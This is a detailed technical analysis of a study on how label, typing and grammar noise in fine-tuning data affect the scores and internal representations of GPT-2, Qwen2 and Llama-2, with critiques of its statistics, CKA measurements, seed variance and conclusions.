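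Each corrupted training set had one type of noise in 20%, 30% or 40% of its examples. Depending on the task, label noise flipped the sentiment label, replaced the answer with a random one from elsewhere in the training set, or paired the English sentence with an unrelated French one. Typing noise deleted, swapped, inserted or substituted a character in about 10% of an example's input words. Grammar noise altered about 15% of the words by rule, for example by turning "was" into "were" or "an" into "a". Including one trained on clean data, there were ten fine-tuned versions of each model for each task, or 90 in total.

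The same corruption rate damages the data by different amounts depending on the type of noise. At a rate of 40%, typing noise garbles about 4% of input words, while label noise makes 40% of targets wrong. The experiments can show which corruption is worse for a given number of affected examples, but not for a given amount of changed text.

### Training settings

The loss covered only the answer, not the prompt. Qwen2 and Llama-2 used QLoRA adapters, with the frozen weights compressed to four bits each. The table shows how many times each model went through its training data, how many weight updates this took at the paper's batch sizes, and the rank of the adapters.

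| Model | Sentiment | Question answering | Translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 3 passes, 938 updates | 3 passes, 938 updates | 30 passes, 18,750 updates |
| Qwen2 | 3 passes, 375 updates, rank 8 | 2 passes, 625 updates, rank 16 | 3 passes, 1,875 updates, rank 32 |
| Llama-2 | 3 passes, 1,875 updates, rank 32 | 2 passes, 2,500 updates, rank 16 | 10 passes, 6,250 updates, rank 128 |

Llama-2's learning rate for question answering was also ten times that of GPT-2 and Qwen2, and its batch size was a quarter of theirs. The models in this study therefore never differ in size alone. The settings also affect how much a model can memorise, since GPT-2 was trained on each wrong translation 30 times and Qwen2 only three times.

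### Scores on clean test data

The table gives accuracy for sentiment, F1 for question answering and BLEU for translation, rounded to one decimal. For typing and grammar noise, it shows the range of scores across the three noise rates. The last column gives the relative drop from the clean model's score when 40% of the labels are wrong.

| Task and model | Before fine-tuning | Clean | 20% wrong labels | 30% | 40% | Typing noise | Grammar noise | Loss at 40% |
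|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, GPT-2 | 0.1 | 91.3 | 90.7 | 88.8 | 75.5 | 90.9–91.7 | 91.3–91.4 | 17% |
| Sentiment, Qwen2 | 70.0 | 94.4 | 90.7 | 81.6 | 57.7 | 94.0–94.2 | 94.2–94.5 | 39% |
| Sentiment, Llama-2 | 1.1 | 94.1 | 91.6 | 95.1 | 85.1 | 94.0–94.4 | 93.8–94.4 | 10% |
| Questions, GPT-2 | 8.1 | 35.5 | 33.7 | 32.6 | 31.6 | 34.9–44.0 | 35.7–35.8 | 11% |
| Questions, Qwen2 | 41.0 | 68.0 | 60.9 | 51.9 | 49.7 | 69.6–70.0 | 70.5–70.7 | 27% |
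| Questions, Llama-2 | 20.0 | 85.7 | 79.0 | 52.2 | 73.9 | 83.7–86.9 | 85.2–86.5 | 14% |
| Translation, GPT-2 | 0.3 | 5.1 | 3.8 | 2.5 | 1.8 | 4.8–5.0 | 5.0–5.1 | 64% |
| Translation, Qwen2 | 18.3 | 44.8 | 43.5 | 42.4 | 42.7 | 44.5–45.4 | 44.0–44.9 | 5% |
| Translation, Llama-2 | 16.6 | 52.0 | 51.9 | 50.0 | 50.4 | 51.7–53.1 | 51.9–52.7 | 3% |

The near-zero sentiment scores before fine-tuning are mostly due to output format. An answer counts only if the generated text matches the label, and a model without fine-tuning can easily continue the prompt with something else.

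The mean relative drop in score is 7% with 20% wrong labels, 16% with 30% and 21% with 40%. The 21% is the paper's headline figure, but it would be 16% without GPT-2's translation result. GPT-2 barely learned to translate even from clean data, so its 64% drop is a fall of 3.2 BLEU points from a score of 5.1. The ranking of the three kinds of noise is much more reliable, with label noise giving the lowest score in 26 of the 27 combinations of model, task and noise rate.

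Typing and grammar noise had almost no consistent effect. Only 12 of the 27 scores with typing noise are higher than the clean model's, although according to the paper typing noise mostly improved scores. With grammar noise, 16 of 27 are higher. In total, 28 scores are higher and 26 are lower, about what one would expect if the noise did nothing and the scores varied by chance. The only consistent gain is Qwen2's on question answering, between 1.6 and 2.7 points in all six conditions. But those six comparisons all use the same clean run, so an unusually low score on that run would produce all six gains.

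Llama-2's results don't get steadily worse as the share of wrong labels grows. Its sentiment accuracy goes from 91.6% to 95.1% to 85.1%, and its F1 on questions from 79.0 to 52.2 to 73.9. The one-point gain in accuracy over clean training at 30% flips is only ten reviews out of 1,000 and could easily be chance. The drop in F1 to 52.2 is far too large for that explanation, and there is no obvious reason why 30% wrong answers should do more harm than 40%. Unstable training seems more likely, particularly as this condition used the study's highest learning rate and smallest batch size. The main table has one run per condition, and when the researchers repeated Llama-2's sentiment training at 40% flips with other random seeds, accuracy ranged from 27.2% to 95.7%, so small differences between Llama-2's conditions mean very little.

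The paper also concludes that noise harms smaller models more in sentiment and translation, and larger ones more in question answering. At 40% label noise, its results support only the claim about translation. The mid-sized Qwen2's performance fell more than twice as much as the smaller GPT-2's in sentiment, and it fell the most of the three in question answering. Larger size does not reliably protect a model either. *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?* (2025) reports a dramatic drop in the technical performance of OpenAI's GPT-4o after fine-tuning on data of which only 10% was incorrect. The comparison is with GPT-4o before any fine-tuning, so some of the drop may come from the fine-tuning itself.

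GPT-2's reported F1 of 43.97 with 40% typing noise is probably a misprint of 34.97. It is more than eight points above clean training, while the scores at 20% and 30% noise are 35.28 and 34.93. The sentiment accuracies also contain errors. With 1,000 test reviews, each accuracy must be a multiple of 0.1%, yet 31 of the paper's 33 have a nonzero second decimal, such as 91.33% and 57.72%. That decimal is never above 3, which would have less than a one in a trillion chance of happening if second decimals were random. Adding a stray digit to one-decimal results would produce this pattern, but the paper does not explain it. These discrepancies are at most 0.03 points, too small to change any comparison between conditions.

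### Which labels the researchers flipped

The paper's main text doesn't explain how the researchers chose which reviews to mislabel. Its appendix compares two methods for GPT-2 at a 40% flip rate. Accuracy was 82.3% when the reviews were chosen at random and 75.5% when they were chosen by "influence". The main table lists 75.51% for GPT-2 at the same rate, so the main GPT-2 result appears to come from reviews chosen by influence.

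Influence is an estimate of how much one training example affects a model's behavior on others. *First is Not Really Better Than Last* (2025) tests gradient-based estimates of influence on deliberately corrupted versions of the GLUE language tasks. In a simple version, if g is the gradient of the loss on a training review and g′ is the gradient on a test review, a training step of size η on the training review changes the loss on the test review by about −η g·g′. Training reviews whose gradients have large dot products with those of many test reviews affect the model most, and flipping their labels pushes it toward wrong predictions.

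The clean model scored 91.3%. Random flips lowered that by 9.0 points and chosen flips by 15.8. If the flipped labels for the other models were also chosen this way, the average loss of 21% overstates the effect of random mistakes. The ideal log-odds assume a uniform flip rate, but with chosen flips the rate among the most influential reviews could exceed one half. Human annotators don't select reviews by gradient, but they don't err at random either, and the paper doesn't show which condition is closer to their mistakes.

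Only GPT-2 had full fine-tuning, so a difference between it and the other models might come from the training method. The researchers therefore also trained GPT-2 with LoRA on sentiment, as the same appendix reports. With 40% of labels flipped, it scored 73.9%, compared with 75.5% under full fine-tuning. The small gap suggests that the training method had little effect on accuracy in this one task. The lower LoRA score also conflicts slightly with earlier research, cited in the paper, that found adapters more robust to wrong labels than full fine-tuning.

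*Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* infers from this result that the training method does not drive the differences in representation between the models. The result doesn't support that inference, because the ablation compares only accuracies. The hidden states could still differ between LoRA and full fine-tuning, particularly because full fine-tuning can also change GPT-2's output head. A direct test would have computed CKA between the clean and noisy LoRA versions of GPT-2 and compared it with the values under full fine-tuning. The appendix also describes the ablation as plain LoRA, so the ablation probably did not test the effect of four-bit compression.

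### Attention weights barely move

The KL divergence between the clean and noisy models' attention weights was very small in every task. It grew with the noise rate, and label noise generally produced the largest values, except in Llama-2's question answering. Most of the change was in the initial layers of GPT-2 and Qwen2 and in the initial to middle layers of Llama-2, except in Llama-2's question-answering run with 40% typing noise. The rank correlations followed the same pattern, so the order of the most attended tokens changed only marginally.

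The paper concludes that noise mainly changes the feed-forward part of the network. Its attention measures can't support this, because they don't capture changes to the value vectors or the attention output. In Llama-2's sentiment runs, the adapters have about 80 million trainable parameters across seven matrices per layer. The two matrices that produce the value vectors and the attention output account for 21% of these parameters, and the three feed-forward matrices account for 58%. A substantial part of the change could have occurred in either group.

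An experiment could separate the two by replacing only the clean model's feed-forward adapters with the noisy model's and measuring how far the late hidden states move towards those of the noisy model. It would then repeat the test with only the value and output adapters replaced. LoRA makes these swaps easy because the corrections are separate matrices added to identical frozen weights, but the paper reports no such experiment. Its attention results show only that, after training on wrong labels, the models on average still attend to the same tokens in roughly the same proportions, so a general failure to attend to the relevant words is an unlikely cause of their errors.

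### Early layers stay similar and late layers diverge

In question answering and translation, the reciprocal rank measured with the logit lens was near zero in the early layers of all three models and higher in later layers. In the label-noise runs, GPT-2's values on question answering stayed below 0.20 even at the top of the network, consistent with its poor F1. The pattern was the same when the researchers averaged over the first five answer tokens, and when they fed the model the correct preceding tokens and checked whether its next token was right. In sentiment, where they used linear probes, the curves did not share this shape, and the gap between the clean and label-noise curves was wider than in any other task.

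CKA between the clean and noisy models was very high in the early layers and generally fell with depth. Label noise lowered it more than the other types of corruption did, and in most cases a higher noise rate lowered it further. The paper reports values of 0.11 to 0.42 for noisy models, compared with at least 0.89 between clean models that differ only in random seed. Centered cosine similarity followed the same pattern. High CKA alone would allow the early layers' representations to be rotated, but high cosine similarity largely rules that out. Together, the two measures suggest that the early layers mostly keep the representations that clean training would have produced.

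The evidence for the late layers is harder to interpret. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* proposes that noise primarily affects the layers with the most task information, because CKA falls over roughly the same layers in which logit lens results improve. But any two quantities that change steadily with depth will line up like this, even if they are unrelated. Late layers also change most when a model is fine-tuned on clean data. The paper also infers from the near-zero reciprocal ranks that the early layers contain no task-specific information, but the ranks do not show this.

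Qwen2's translation runs are the exception to this rule. Their early layers were not generally more similar than the later ones, even though the logit lens still improved with depth. The paper doesn't explain this. One possible cause is the learning rate, which was four times Qwen2's rate for sentiment and ten times its rate for question answering. Larger steps might have altered the early layers more. If so, the location of the change depends partly on the size of the training steps. The same runs lost only 5% of their BLEU score at 40% label noise, so changes in the early layers did little harm to the translations.

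A low CKA in the late layers could also reflect only reduced confidence. Qwen2's sentiment model is the best place to check for a more serious problem, because only 57.7% of its answers were correct. If a probe on its last layer still scored about 90%, the layer would contain the sentiment, but the model would be failing to use it properly in its answers. If the probe also scored 58%, the information would be lost, or at least a linear probe couldn't recover it. The paper doesn't establish which is true, because it compares the probes of clean and noisy models with each other but not with the models' own answers.

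### Why wrong targets and wrong inputs act differently

Suppose a review is clearly negative and the model assigns probability p to "negative". If the training label is correct, the gradient of the loss with respect to that word's logit is p − 1, which pushes the logit up. If the label is wrong, the gradient is p, which pushes the logit down. At p = 0.9, a correct label pushes up with strength 0.1 and a wrong one pushes down with strength 0.9, so it takes nine correct labels to cancel one wrong one. Each wrong label pushes harder as the model becomes more confident, until the upward and downward pushes balance at the ideal probability calculated earlier.

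A misspelling never reverses the sign of the gradient. For "The fodo was terrible" with the label "negative", the gradient is still p − 1. If the typo makes the model less sure, p is lower and the push towards the right answer is stronger. In effect, the model learns to give the same answer with or without the typo, which does not make it worse on clean text.

In *A Representation Level Analysis of NMT Model Robustness to Grammatical Errors*, Issam, Semerci and colleagues (2025) examined what this kind of training does inside four translation models, OPUS-MT, M2M100, mBART and NLLB. Each model has an encoder that reads the source sentence and a decoder that writes the translation. The researchers put one wrong article, preposition or noun number into each source sentence where possible, kept the correct translation, and fine-tuned only the encoder. They fine-tuned a second copy of each model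 the same way on clean sentences.

They scored the translations with COMET, a neural measure that agrees better with human judgments than BLEU does. From English to Spanish, article errors lowered the original NLLB's score by 0.74 points. After fine-tuning on clean text, they still lowered it by 0.68 points, but after fine-tuning on faulty text, by only 0.01. Training on faulty text did no harm on clean sentences, and in 9 of the 12 combinations of model and error type it gave slightly better scores on them than clean training did, by up to 0.37 points. They suggest a regularising effect, though most of the gains are tiny.

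Issam and colleagues also used CKA to compare two inputs within the same encoder. They measured the distance, calculated as 1 − CKA, between the hidden states of wrong words and those of the correct words in their place. In the original models this distance generally shrank from layer to layer, probably because both words appear in the same context. In the models trained on faulty text it shrank to almost zero in most cases. The researchers also trained linear probes to detect whether a word was wrong. Detection improved over roughly the first half of the layers in every model. It then generally levelled off in the original and clean-trained models, but got worse in those trained on faulty text. The researchers interpret this to mean that the encoder first detects the error and then moves the word's representation towards the correct form.

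The later layers of the encoder no longer distinguish "a apple" from "an apple", which is an improvement because the translation doesn't need that distinction. Training on flipped sentiment labels instead weakens the distinction between good and bad reviews, which the task requires. If GPT-2, Qwen2 and Llama-2 also learned to ignore errors in their input, that would explain why input noise hardly changed their scores, since the researchers tested them only on clean text, where there was nothing to correct. A test set with typos might have shown a benefit.

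The explanation remains a hypothesis for these models. Issam and colleagues examined grammatical errors but no misspellings, and they expect similar behavior in models without a separate encoder but didn't test it. In GPT-2 or Llama-2, each token receives information only from the tokens before it, so any correction of "fodo" that depends on the following words, "was terrible", has to happen at a later token. *Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions* offers some support, since garbled training inputs improved the results of instruction-following models in some cases.

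Input noise can do more damage than target noise. *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models to Translate* (2024) reports in an appendix that BLEU fell more noticeably with noise in the source sentences than with noise in the target sentences. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* cites the same work for the opposite finding, that corrupted targets do substantially more damage. The two statements may refer to different settings, but the citation is weak support for a general rule that target noise is worse. If a source sentence is so corrupted that the correct translation no longer follows from it, the pair teaches the model as little as a wrong target would, though typos in a tenth of the words fall far short of that.

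### One wrong answer or many

The earlier calculation implies that replacing answers or translations at random should do less harm than flipping binary labels at the same rate, because the errors are spread over many wrong answers instead of concentrated on one.

The scores tend to support this argument. Guessing between the two labels gives 50% on sentiment, so Qwen2 lost 83% of its margin over guessing when it fell from 94.4% to 57.7%. GPT-2 lost 38% of its margin and Llama-2 lost 20%. In translation, Llama-2 trained on 8,000 unrelated French sentences, ten times each, and still kept 96% of the BLEU points that clean fine-tuning had added. Qwen2 kept 92%. But the three scores have different scales, and Llama-2's collapse on questions at 30% noise doesn't fit. GPT-2's translation losses don't fit either, though the argument applies only to models that can learn the right answer from the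 clean examples, and GPT-2 hardly could.

Translation may also be a special case because a wrong translation, unlike a wrong sentiment label, has parts that do little harm to learn. The loss is computed on each word of the target, which the model predicts from the target's earlier words. If an English sentence about swimming is paired with "C'est la saison des fraises" ("It's strawberry season"), the start of the French sentence is wrong as a translation. But "fraises" is an ordinary way to continue "C'est la saison des", so learning it does little harm to the model's French.

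The high BLEU scores also depend partly on how the text was generated. The researchers always took the most probable next token. An ideal model trained with 40% unrelated translations would give the right sentence a probability of about 0.6, so this method would select it every time. Sampling from the model's probabilities would produce unrelated sentences about 40% of the time. A small loss of BLEU is therefore compatible with a large change in the model's probabilities and accompanying changes in its hidden states.

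More direct evidence comes from experiments that vary how concentrated the errors are. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Delusions of Large Language Models*, fine-tuned models on questions about fictional entities, so that earlier knowledge couldn't interfere. The wrong answers were concentrated on a few alternatives in one condition and dispersed in the other. As the share of wrong answers grew, accuracy fell faster with concentrated errors. Wrong answers given with more confidence than the model's average for correct ones also rose faster. The paper shows these results as curves, without numbers in the text, and it inconsistently describes confident errors in the dispersed condition as both rising slowly and declining. The difference in accuracy is still what the calculation predicts.

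An older translation experiment shows how much the effect of corrupted data can depend on the kind of error. Khayrallah and Koehn (2018), in *On the Impact of Various Types of Noise on Neural Machine Translation*, added faulty sentence pairs to a clean German–English training set and trained recurrent networks on it. Adding as many mismatched pairs as there were clean ones lowered BLEU from 27.2 to 25.3. When the faulty pairs had the German sentence copied as its own translation, adding 5% cut BLEU to 17.6, and adding as many as there were clean pairs cut it to 3.2. With 20% of such pairs, 60% of the system's outputs were exact copies of the input. Copying is a very simple rule for a network to learn, whereas mismatched pairs share no rule. These networks had no pretraining, so the effect sizes may not carry over to Llama-2.

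Reinforcement learning has shown a similar contrast. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) studies models that learn from an automatic checker's verdicts on their answers. Models trained with a clean checker scored 85.6. Those trained with a checker that accepted a random 20% of wrong answers scored 84.0, but those trained with one that systematically accepted wrong numbers with a relative error below 1 scored 66.9. The systematic checker may also have made more mistakes overall, so predictability may not explain the whole gap. In these experiments, the most damaging errors were ones a model could learn to reproduce. A model can also learn to reproduce flipped sentiment labels when the flips follow a pattern in the reviews, and choosing reviews by influence could create such a pattern.

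## Changed representations behind unchanged answers, and the effect of the random seed

A CKA value for a whole test set doesn't show which inputs lowered it. If the hidden states had changed only for the reviews that the noisy model now gets wrong, its accuracy would be a fair guide to how much they had changed. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* therefore splits the test items of its label-noise runs into "robust" items, whose predictions stayed the same after noisy training, and "vulnerable" items, whose predictions changed. The split doesn't depend on correctness, so an item that both models get wrong in the same way is robust.

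### Answers that changed and answers that did not

The gap in CKA between robust and vulnerable reviews was widest for Qwen2's sentiment model with 40% of labels flipped. At the final layer, CKA between the clean and noisy models was 0.612 on the robust reviews and 0.260 on the vulnerable ones. The models' accuracies limit how large each group can be. The clean model got 944 of 1,000 reviews right and the noisy one 577, so at least 367 answers changed. Beyond those 367, each new error by the noisy model must be matched by a correction of one of the clean model's 56 errors, so at most 367 + 2 × 56 = 479 answers changed.

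Sorting items by whether their answer changed creates part of the gap in cosine similarity between vulnerable items and the rest. Qwen2's output head is frozen, so the model's choice between the two labels depends on which side of a fixed boundary the final hidden state falls. The answer changes only when the state crosses that boundary. It is therefore unsurprising that the paper found lower last-layer cosine similarity for vulnerable items in most cases.

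The effect on CKA is less direct, because CKA ignores reflections and depends on which classes a group contains. Suppose a noisy model keeps each review's class coordinate (3 or −3) but replaces a second coordinate (1 or −1) with an unrelated one of the same size. On equal numbers of good and bad reviews, CKA is 81/82, or about 0.99. On bad reviews alone, it is 0, because subtracting the group's average removes the class coordinate. If Qwen2's noisy model failed mainly by classifying bad reviews as good, its vulnerable group would be mostly bad reviews, which could explain some of the gap.

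The largest gap in the logit lens results is even closer to a restatement of the split between robust and vulnerable items. In Llama-2 at 40% label noise, the mean reciprocal rank of the correct first token at the final layer was 0.740 for robust items and 0.365 for vulnerable ones. It is unclear from the paper's text whether these values come from question answering or translation. At the final layer, the lens gives the model's own output, so when a right answer turns into a wrong one that starts with a different token, the correct token ranks second at best and its reciprocal rank can't exceed 0.5.

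An average of 0.365 is quite high for wrong answers. The correct token may usually have come second or third, or it may have come first for about a third of the items, where the answers differ only in later words, and far down the list for the rest. Ranks from earlier layers would be more informative. For example, if the correct token ranked first at layer 25 but third at the output, later layers would have overridden it.

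Llama-2's question answering is an exception to the CKA pattern, with slightly higher CKA for the vulnerable items than for the robust ones at several layers and noise rates. The paper suggests that unstable training may be the reason. Group size is another possible cause, because small samples inflate CKA. With effectively 50 directions, as in the earlier estimate, unrelated representations would have an expected CKA of about 0.33 on 100 items and 0.05 on 900. A small vulnerable group could therefore score higher even if its representations were no better preserved. In Qwen2's sentiment run, the vulnerable group was the smaller one, so this bias narrows the reported gap.

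The CKA of 0.612 for Qwen2's robust reviews is more informative than the gap, because it is well below 1 even though the selection favors similarity here. This supports the paper's conclusion that task performance alone underestimates how much the representations change.

They don't show that the noisy model re-encoded sentiment. The robust reviews were selected because their answers didn't change, and the head is frozen, so the clean model's decision rule still gives the old answer on every one of them. Reduced confidence might explain the drop in CKA, as it did in the two-dimensional example where the class axis shrank. One could test this by comparing each review's log-odds in the two models, then checking whether the rest of the hidden state also changed.

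A high similarity score wouldn't have ruled out a change either. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (Chopra, 2026) reports that the cosine similarity between a model's activations before and after fine-tuning remains very high, but that their sparse autoencoder features diverge significantly. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites each hidden state as a combination of a few features from a large learned set. Both results can hold because large components dominate the cosine similarity, so it can stay high when smaller ones change. The autoencoder was trained on the original model, though, so some of the divergence may arise because it represents the fine-tuned activations less accurately.

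Some answers would have changed even without wrong labels. Bui, Savova and Wang (2025), in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds*, fine-tuned language models with different random seeds on the GLUE and SuperGLUE task collections. They found that the overall scores and the predictions for individual test items both varied significantly.

This matters most at low noise rates. With 20% of labels flipped, GPT-2 got only six fewer reviews right than after clean training, although up to 180 of its answers may have changed. Two clean models that each made 87 errors, as GPT-2 did, could disagree on up to 174 reviews. The vulnerable group in that run may therefore consist largely of reviews on which two clean models would differ anyway. Such disagreement can't explain most of the 367 or more answers that changed for Qwen2 with 40% of labels flipped, because two clean models with 56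 errors each can disagree on at most 112 reviews.

A second noisy run would help with the selection problem, because researchers could sort the reviews by their answers in one run and measure the hidden states in the other. If the gap persisted, it would show that some reviews are more vulnerable in general, not only in the run used to select them.

### Four runs with 40% flipped labels

The seed determines the order of the training examples and the adapters' random starting values. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* repeated Llama-2's sentiment training with three more seeds. The table also includes the run from the main results, which used seed 42.

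| Seed | Accuracy, clean labels | Accuracy, 40% flipped | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.5% | 95.7% | +1.2 |
| 42 | 94.1% | 85.1% | −9.0 |
| 22 | 94.5% | 83.5% | −11.0 |
| 7 | 94.0% | 27.2% | −66.8 |

The four clean models score within half a point of one another, while the noisy ones span 68.5 points. The noisy models average 72.9%, a relative loss of 23%. In the main results, Llama-2 lost 10% and GPT-2 lost 17%, so Llama-2's seed determines which of the two looks more robust.

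The paper infers that Llama-2 is near a critical threshold at this noise rate, where the seed can determine whether training produces a robust or a collapsed model. The runs are compatible with a threshold but don't establish one, since they all use the same noise rate. A better test would be to train with several seeds at each of 20%, 30%, 40% and 50% flipped labels. If there is a threshold near 40%, collapses should be rare at 30% and common at 50%. If they were about equally common at every rate, the training settings would be a more likely cause.

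### What 27.2% accuracy could mean

Seed 7's score of 27.2% is lower than one would expect from a simple loss of information. A model that couldn't tell good reviews from bad ones, but always answered "positive" or "negative", would be right about half the time on balanced data. With 1,000 reviews, seed 7's score is 14 standard deviations below that. Either the model tended to give the opposite of the correct label, or many of its outputs were neither word.

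Suppose first that every output was a valid label. The model was then wrong on 728 reviews, so reversing its answers would give 72.8% accuracy. Its answers depend on the sign of the final hidden state's dot product with a fixed direction, so a linear probe using that direction with the opposite sign would also score 72.8%. Much of the sentiment information would still be in the final layer, but reversed. If the middle layers still encoded sentiment as the clean model does, the later layers would have overridden it. Reflections don't change CKA, so it can't detect a pure reversal, but the clean model's probe would score well below 50%.

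Most labels are still correct at a 40% flip rate, so it isn't obvious why a model would learn to reverse them. Reversal would be easier to explain if the researchers chose the flipped reviews by influence, as they seem to have done for GPT-2. Even so, the model trained with seed 1 learned the correct rule under the same noise.

The other possibility is that the model produced invalid text, which is probably the main reason Llama-2 scored 1.1% before fine-tuning. Seed 7's model would score about 27% if it gave a valid label for 29% of the reviews and was as accurate on those as the clean model, or if it gave a valid label for 54% and chose those labels at random. In the first case, the sentiment information could be intact in every layer, with some third word outranking both labels at the output. In the second, the information might be lost.

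Wrong labels would not teach a model to produce invalid text, because a flipped label is still "positive" or "negative" and the gradient always pushes the output towards one of those words. Invalid text would suggest that the optimisation had failed. The paper reports only the accuracy of this run. Counting how often the model answered "positive", "negative" or something else, separately for good and bad reviews, would show whether it had reversed the labels or produced invalid text. Comparing only the logits of the two label words would then show whether the model still ranked them correctly.

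Replacing some of the failed model's layers with clean ones could show where the failure occurs. *Stop Replacing Noise with Noise* (2026) describes this kind of repair in image classifiers. On CIFAR-10N, a set of small photographs labeled by human annotators, repairing the later stages gave results more than 11 points better than repairing the first two. The name of the later-stage repair, "Suffix34h", suggests that it also replaced the output head, which may explain some of the advantage. In Llama-2, one could replace seed 7's upper-layer adapters with a clean model's. If that restored the accuracy, the lower layers must still be passing on information about the sentiment.

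### Clean models compared with each other

Seeds can change hidden states as well as scores, so a low CKA between a clean and a noisy model is meaningful only when compared with a baseline. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* reports that CKA between clean models trained with different seeds was at least 0.890, versus 0.11 to 0.42 for the noisy conditions.

The appendix doesn't specify the model, task, layers or seeds used for these numbers. They appear directly after the Llama-2 sentiment runs, so they probably come from those runs. Since CKA stays high in the early layers, the range for noisy labels most likely describes late layers. Comparing it with the clean baseline is fair only if the baseline includes the same layers.

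*Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (2021) used a similar baseline, comparing five pairs of BERT models that differed only in their pretraining seed. It then tested the effect of deleting components from a layer's representation, meaning directions along which its hidden states vary. The CKA distance from the original exceeded the average distance between seeds only after almost all the components had been deleted. A CKA similarity well below a seed baseline is thus a sign of a large change, but a score within the baseline doesn't show that a layer has kept all its information. The Llama-2 baseline should be stricter than BERT's, because all the Llama-2 models start from the same pretrained weights.

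Evidence from image classifiers makes it less likely that low CKA is specific to Llama-2's unstable training. *Stop Replacing Noise with Noise* compares classifiers trained on noisy labels with one trained on clean labels, and averages CKA over four stages of the network. The average fell from 0.72 to 0.65 and then 0.53 as the rate of artificial label errors on CIFAR-10 rose. With human labels, it was 0.76 when the labels combined several annotators' answers and 0.68 for the "worst" label set. These averages include early stages, so they aren't directly comparable with the range of 0.11 to 0.42.

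Seed 1 could be the clearest example of nearly equal scores with different internal geometry. Its noisy model scored 95.7% and its clean model 94.5%, a difference of 12 reviews. A CKA of 0.3 between them in the late layers would mean that the geometry changed a lot while accuracy barely changed, whereas at 0.9 the low values might come mainly from the runs that lost accuracy. The paper doesn't report CKA for each seed, so it is unclear which is the case.

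### Noisy models compared with each other

The paper's baseline measures the effect of the seed only when the labels are clean, yet the paper takes it as confirmation that the low CKA values reflect the effects of label noise rather than random variation in training. With flipped labels, the spread in accuracy across seeds was more than 100 times as large, so the spread in hidden states could be much larger too.

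Comparing models fine-tuned on wrong labels with each other would show whether the labels change their representations in a similar way. If these models had a CKA of 0.9 with one another and 0.3 with the clean model, the wrong labels would be moving them all towards a similar geometry. If they were as different from each other as from the clean model, the wrong labels would mainly be making the result of training less predictable.

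The comparisons with the clean model can't distinguish these cases. CKA is a cosine, so two models that each have a CKA of 0.89 with a third are each at an angle of 27 degrees to it. They are therefore at most 54 degrees apart, and their CKA with each other is at least 0.58. If each has a CKA of only 0.42 with the third model, the angle is 65 degrees, and their CKA with each other could be anywhere from 0 to 1.

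High similarity among the noisy models wouldn't prove that they had re-encoded the task, since a similar loss of confidence could also produce it. Applying the clean model's probe to all of them would help distinguish the two explanations. Researchers could also vary which reviews have flipped labels. If models trained on different sets of flips were as similar to each other as models trained on the same set, the particular wrong examples would matter little.

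Comparing the models' weights could add evidence about how they compute their answers. One such test, linear mode connectivity, evaluates models whose weights lie on a straight line between those of two trained models. If these intermediate models perform about as well as the trained ones, the two trained models probably use similar mechanisms. *Speculative inferences about path dependence in LLM supervised fine-tuning*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, draws on research of this kind. It argues that fine-tuning produces similar mechanisms in smaller language models whose pretraining was close to convergence, but not in those whose pretraining stopped well short of it, and concludes that the seed probably matters when developers fine-tune the largest models.

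The midpoint between two noisy Llama-2 models would be the average of their adapter corrections BA, since averaging A and B separately doesn't give the same matrix. If the midpoint between seeds 1 and 22 scored about 90%, seed 22 might have learned a weaker version of seed 1's solution. If it scored far below seed 22's 83.5%, that would suggest the two runs had learned to answer in different ways.

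## Why late layers change most even without noise

*Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* concludes that noise mainly affects task-specific layers, because the clean and noisy models differ most near the output. But fine-tuning on correct data also changes late layers most. Two fine-tuned copies of a model may therefore differ most in their late layers whatever causes the difference. If so, its location is weak evidence about the effect of wrong labels.

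Merchant et al. (2020) found in *What Happens To BERT Embeddings During Fine-tuning?* that fine-tuning BERT on question answering or MNLI mostly changed the top few of its 12 layers, while training it to parse sentences changed layers from the fourth or fifth upward. They suggested that much of this pattern could come from vanishing gradients, which shrink as backpropagation carries them down from the loss.

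Early layers also change less than late ones in image classifiers trained from random weights. *Similarity of Pre-trained and Fine-tuned Representations* (2022) therefore warns against interpreting a small change in early layers without comparing it to a second setup.

### Fine-tuning 15 models without label noise

Billa (2026), in *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning*, measured the pattern in 240 fine-tuning runs on 15 models with up to 6.9 billion weights. All were transformers, including BERT, GPT-2 medium, OPT, Pythia and CodeGen, except Mamba, a state-space model, and RWKV, a recurrent network. The training text came from Wikipedia, and the objectives needed no human labels. They included predicting the next word (or hidden words, for BERT-type models), restoring hidden spans, and judging whether one sentence follows another. Two others, SimCSE and Barlow Twins, train a model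 to give similar vectors to two randomly altered encodings of the same sentence.

For each run, Billa recorded the hidden states for 290 fixed inputs before and after fine-tuning, at seven depths from 10% to 100% of the network. Let X and Y be the tables of hidden states before and after, each centered and scaled to an overall size of 1. The Procrustes distance between them is

Δ = ‖X − YR‖,

where R is the rotation or reflection that brings Y closest to X. The distance ranges from 0 to √2, or about 1.41. Billa then fitted a line, Δ = αd + β, to the seven distances, with d as the relative depth. A positive slope α means that change tends to increase towards the output. He also fitted a line to 1 − CKA as a check.

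The slope was positive by both measures in 189 of 190 standard runs on nine models with up to about 350 million weights. The exception, a CodeGen run with Barlow Twins, had a slope close to zero. Twelve further runs on models with 1.3 to 6.9 billion weights also had positive slopes.

Some of this consistency comes from the training settings. Billa trained each combination of model and objective in five ways. One froze the lower half of the layers, and another gave lower layers smaller learning rates, so 76 of the 190 runs favored change in late layers by design. Of the 114 runs without these settings, 113 still had positive slopes.

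A positive slope doesn't mean the last layer changed most. In 16 of the 190 runs, an earlier depth had a larger Procrustes distance, and 13 of those runs used Pythia or CodeGen. In one Pythia run with SimCSE, the distance rose from 0.13 at the first depth to 1.18 at 40%, then fell to 0.57 at the output. The fitted slope was still 0.42, mainly because the first value was low.

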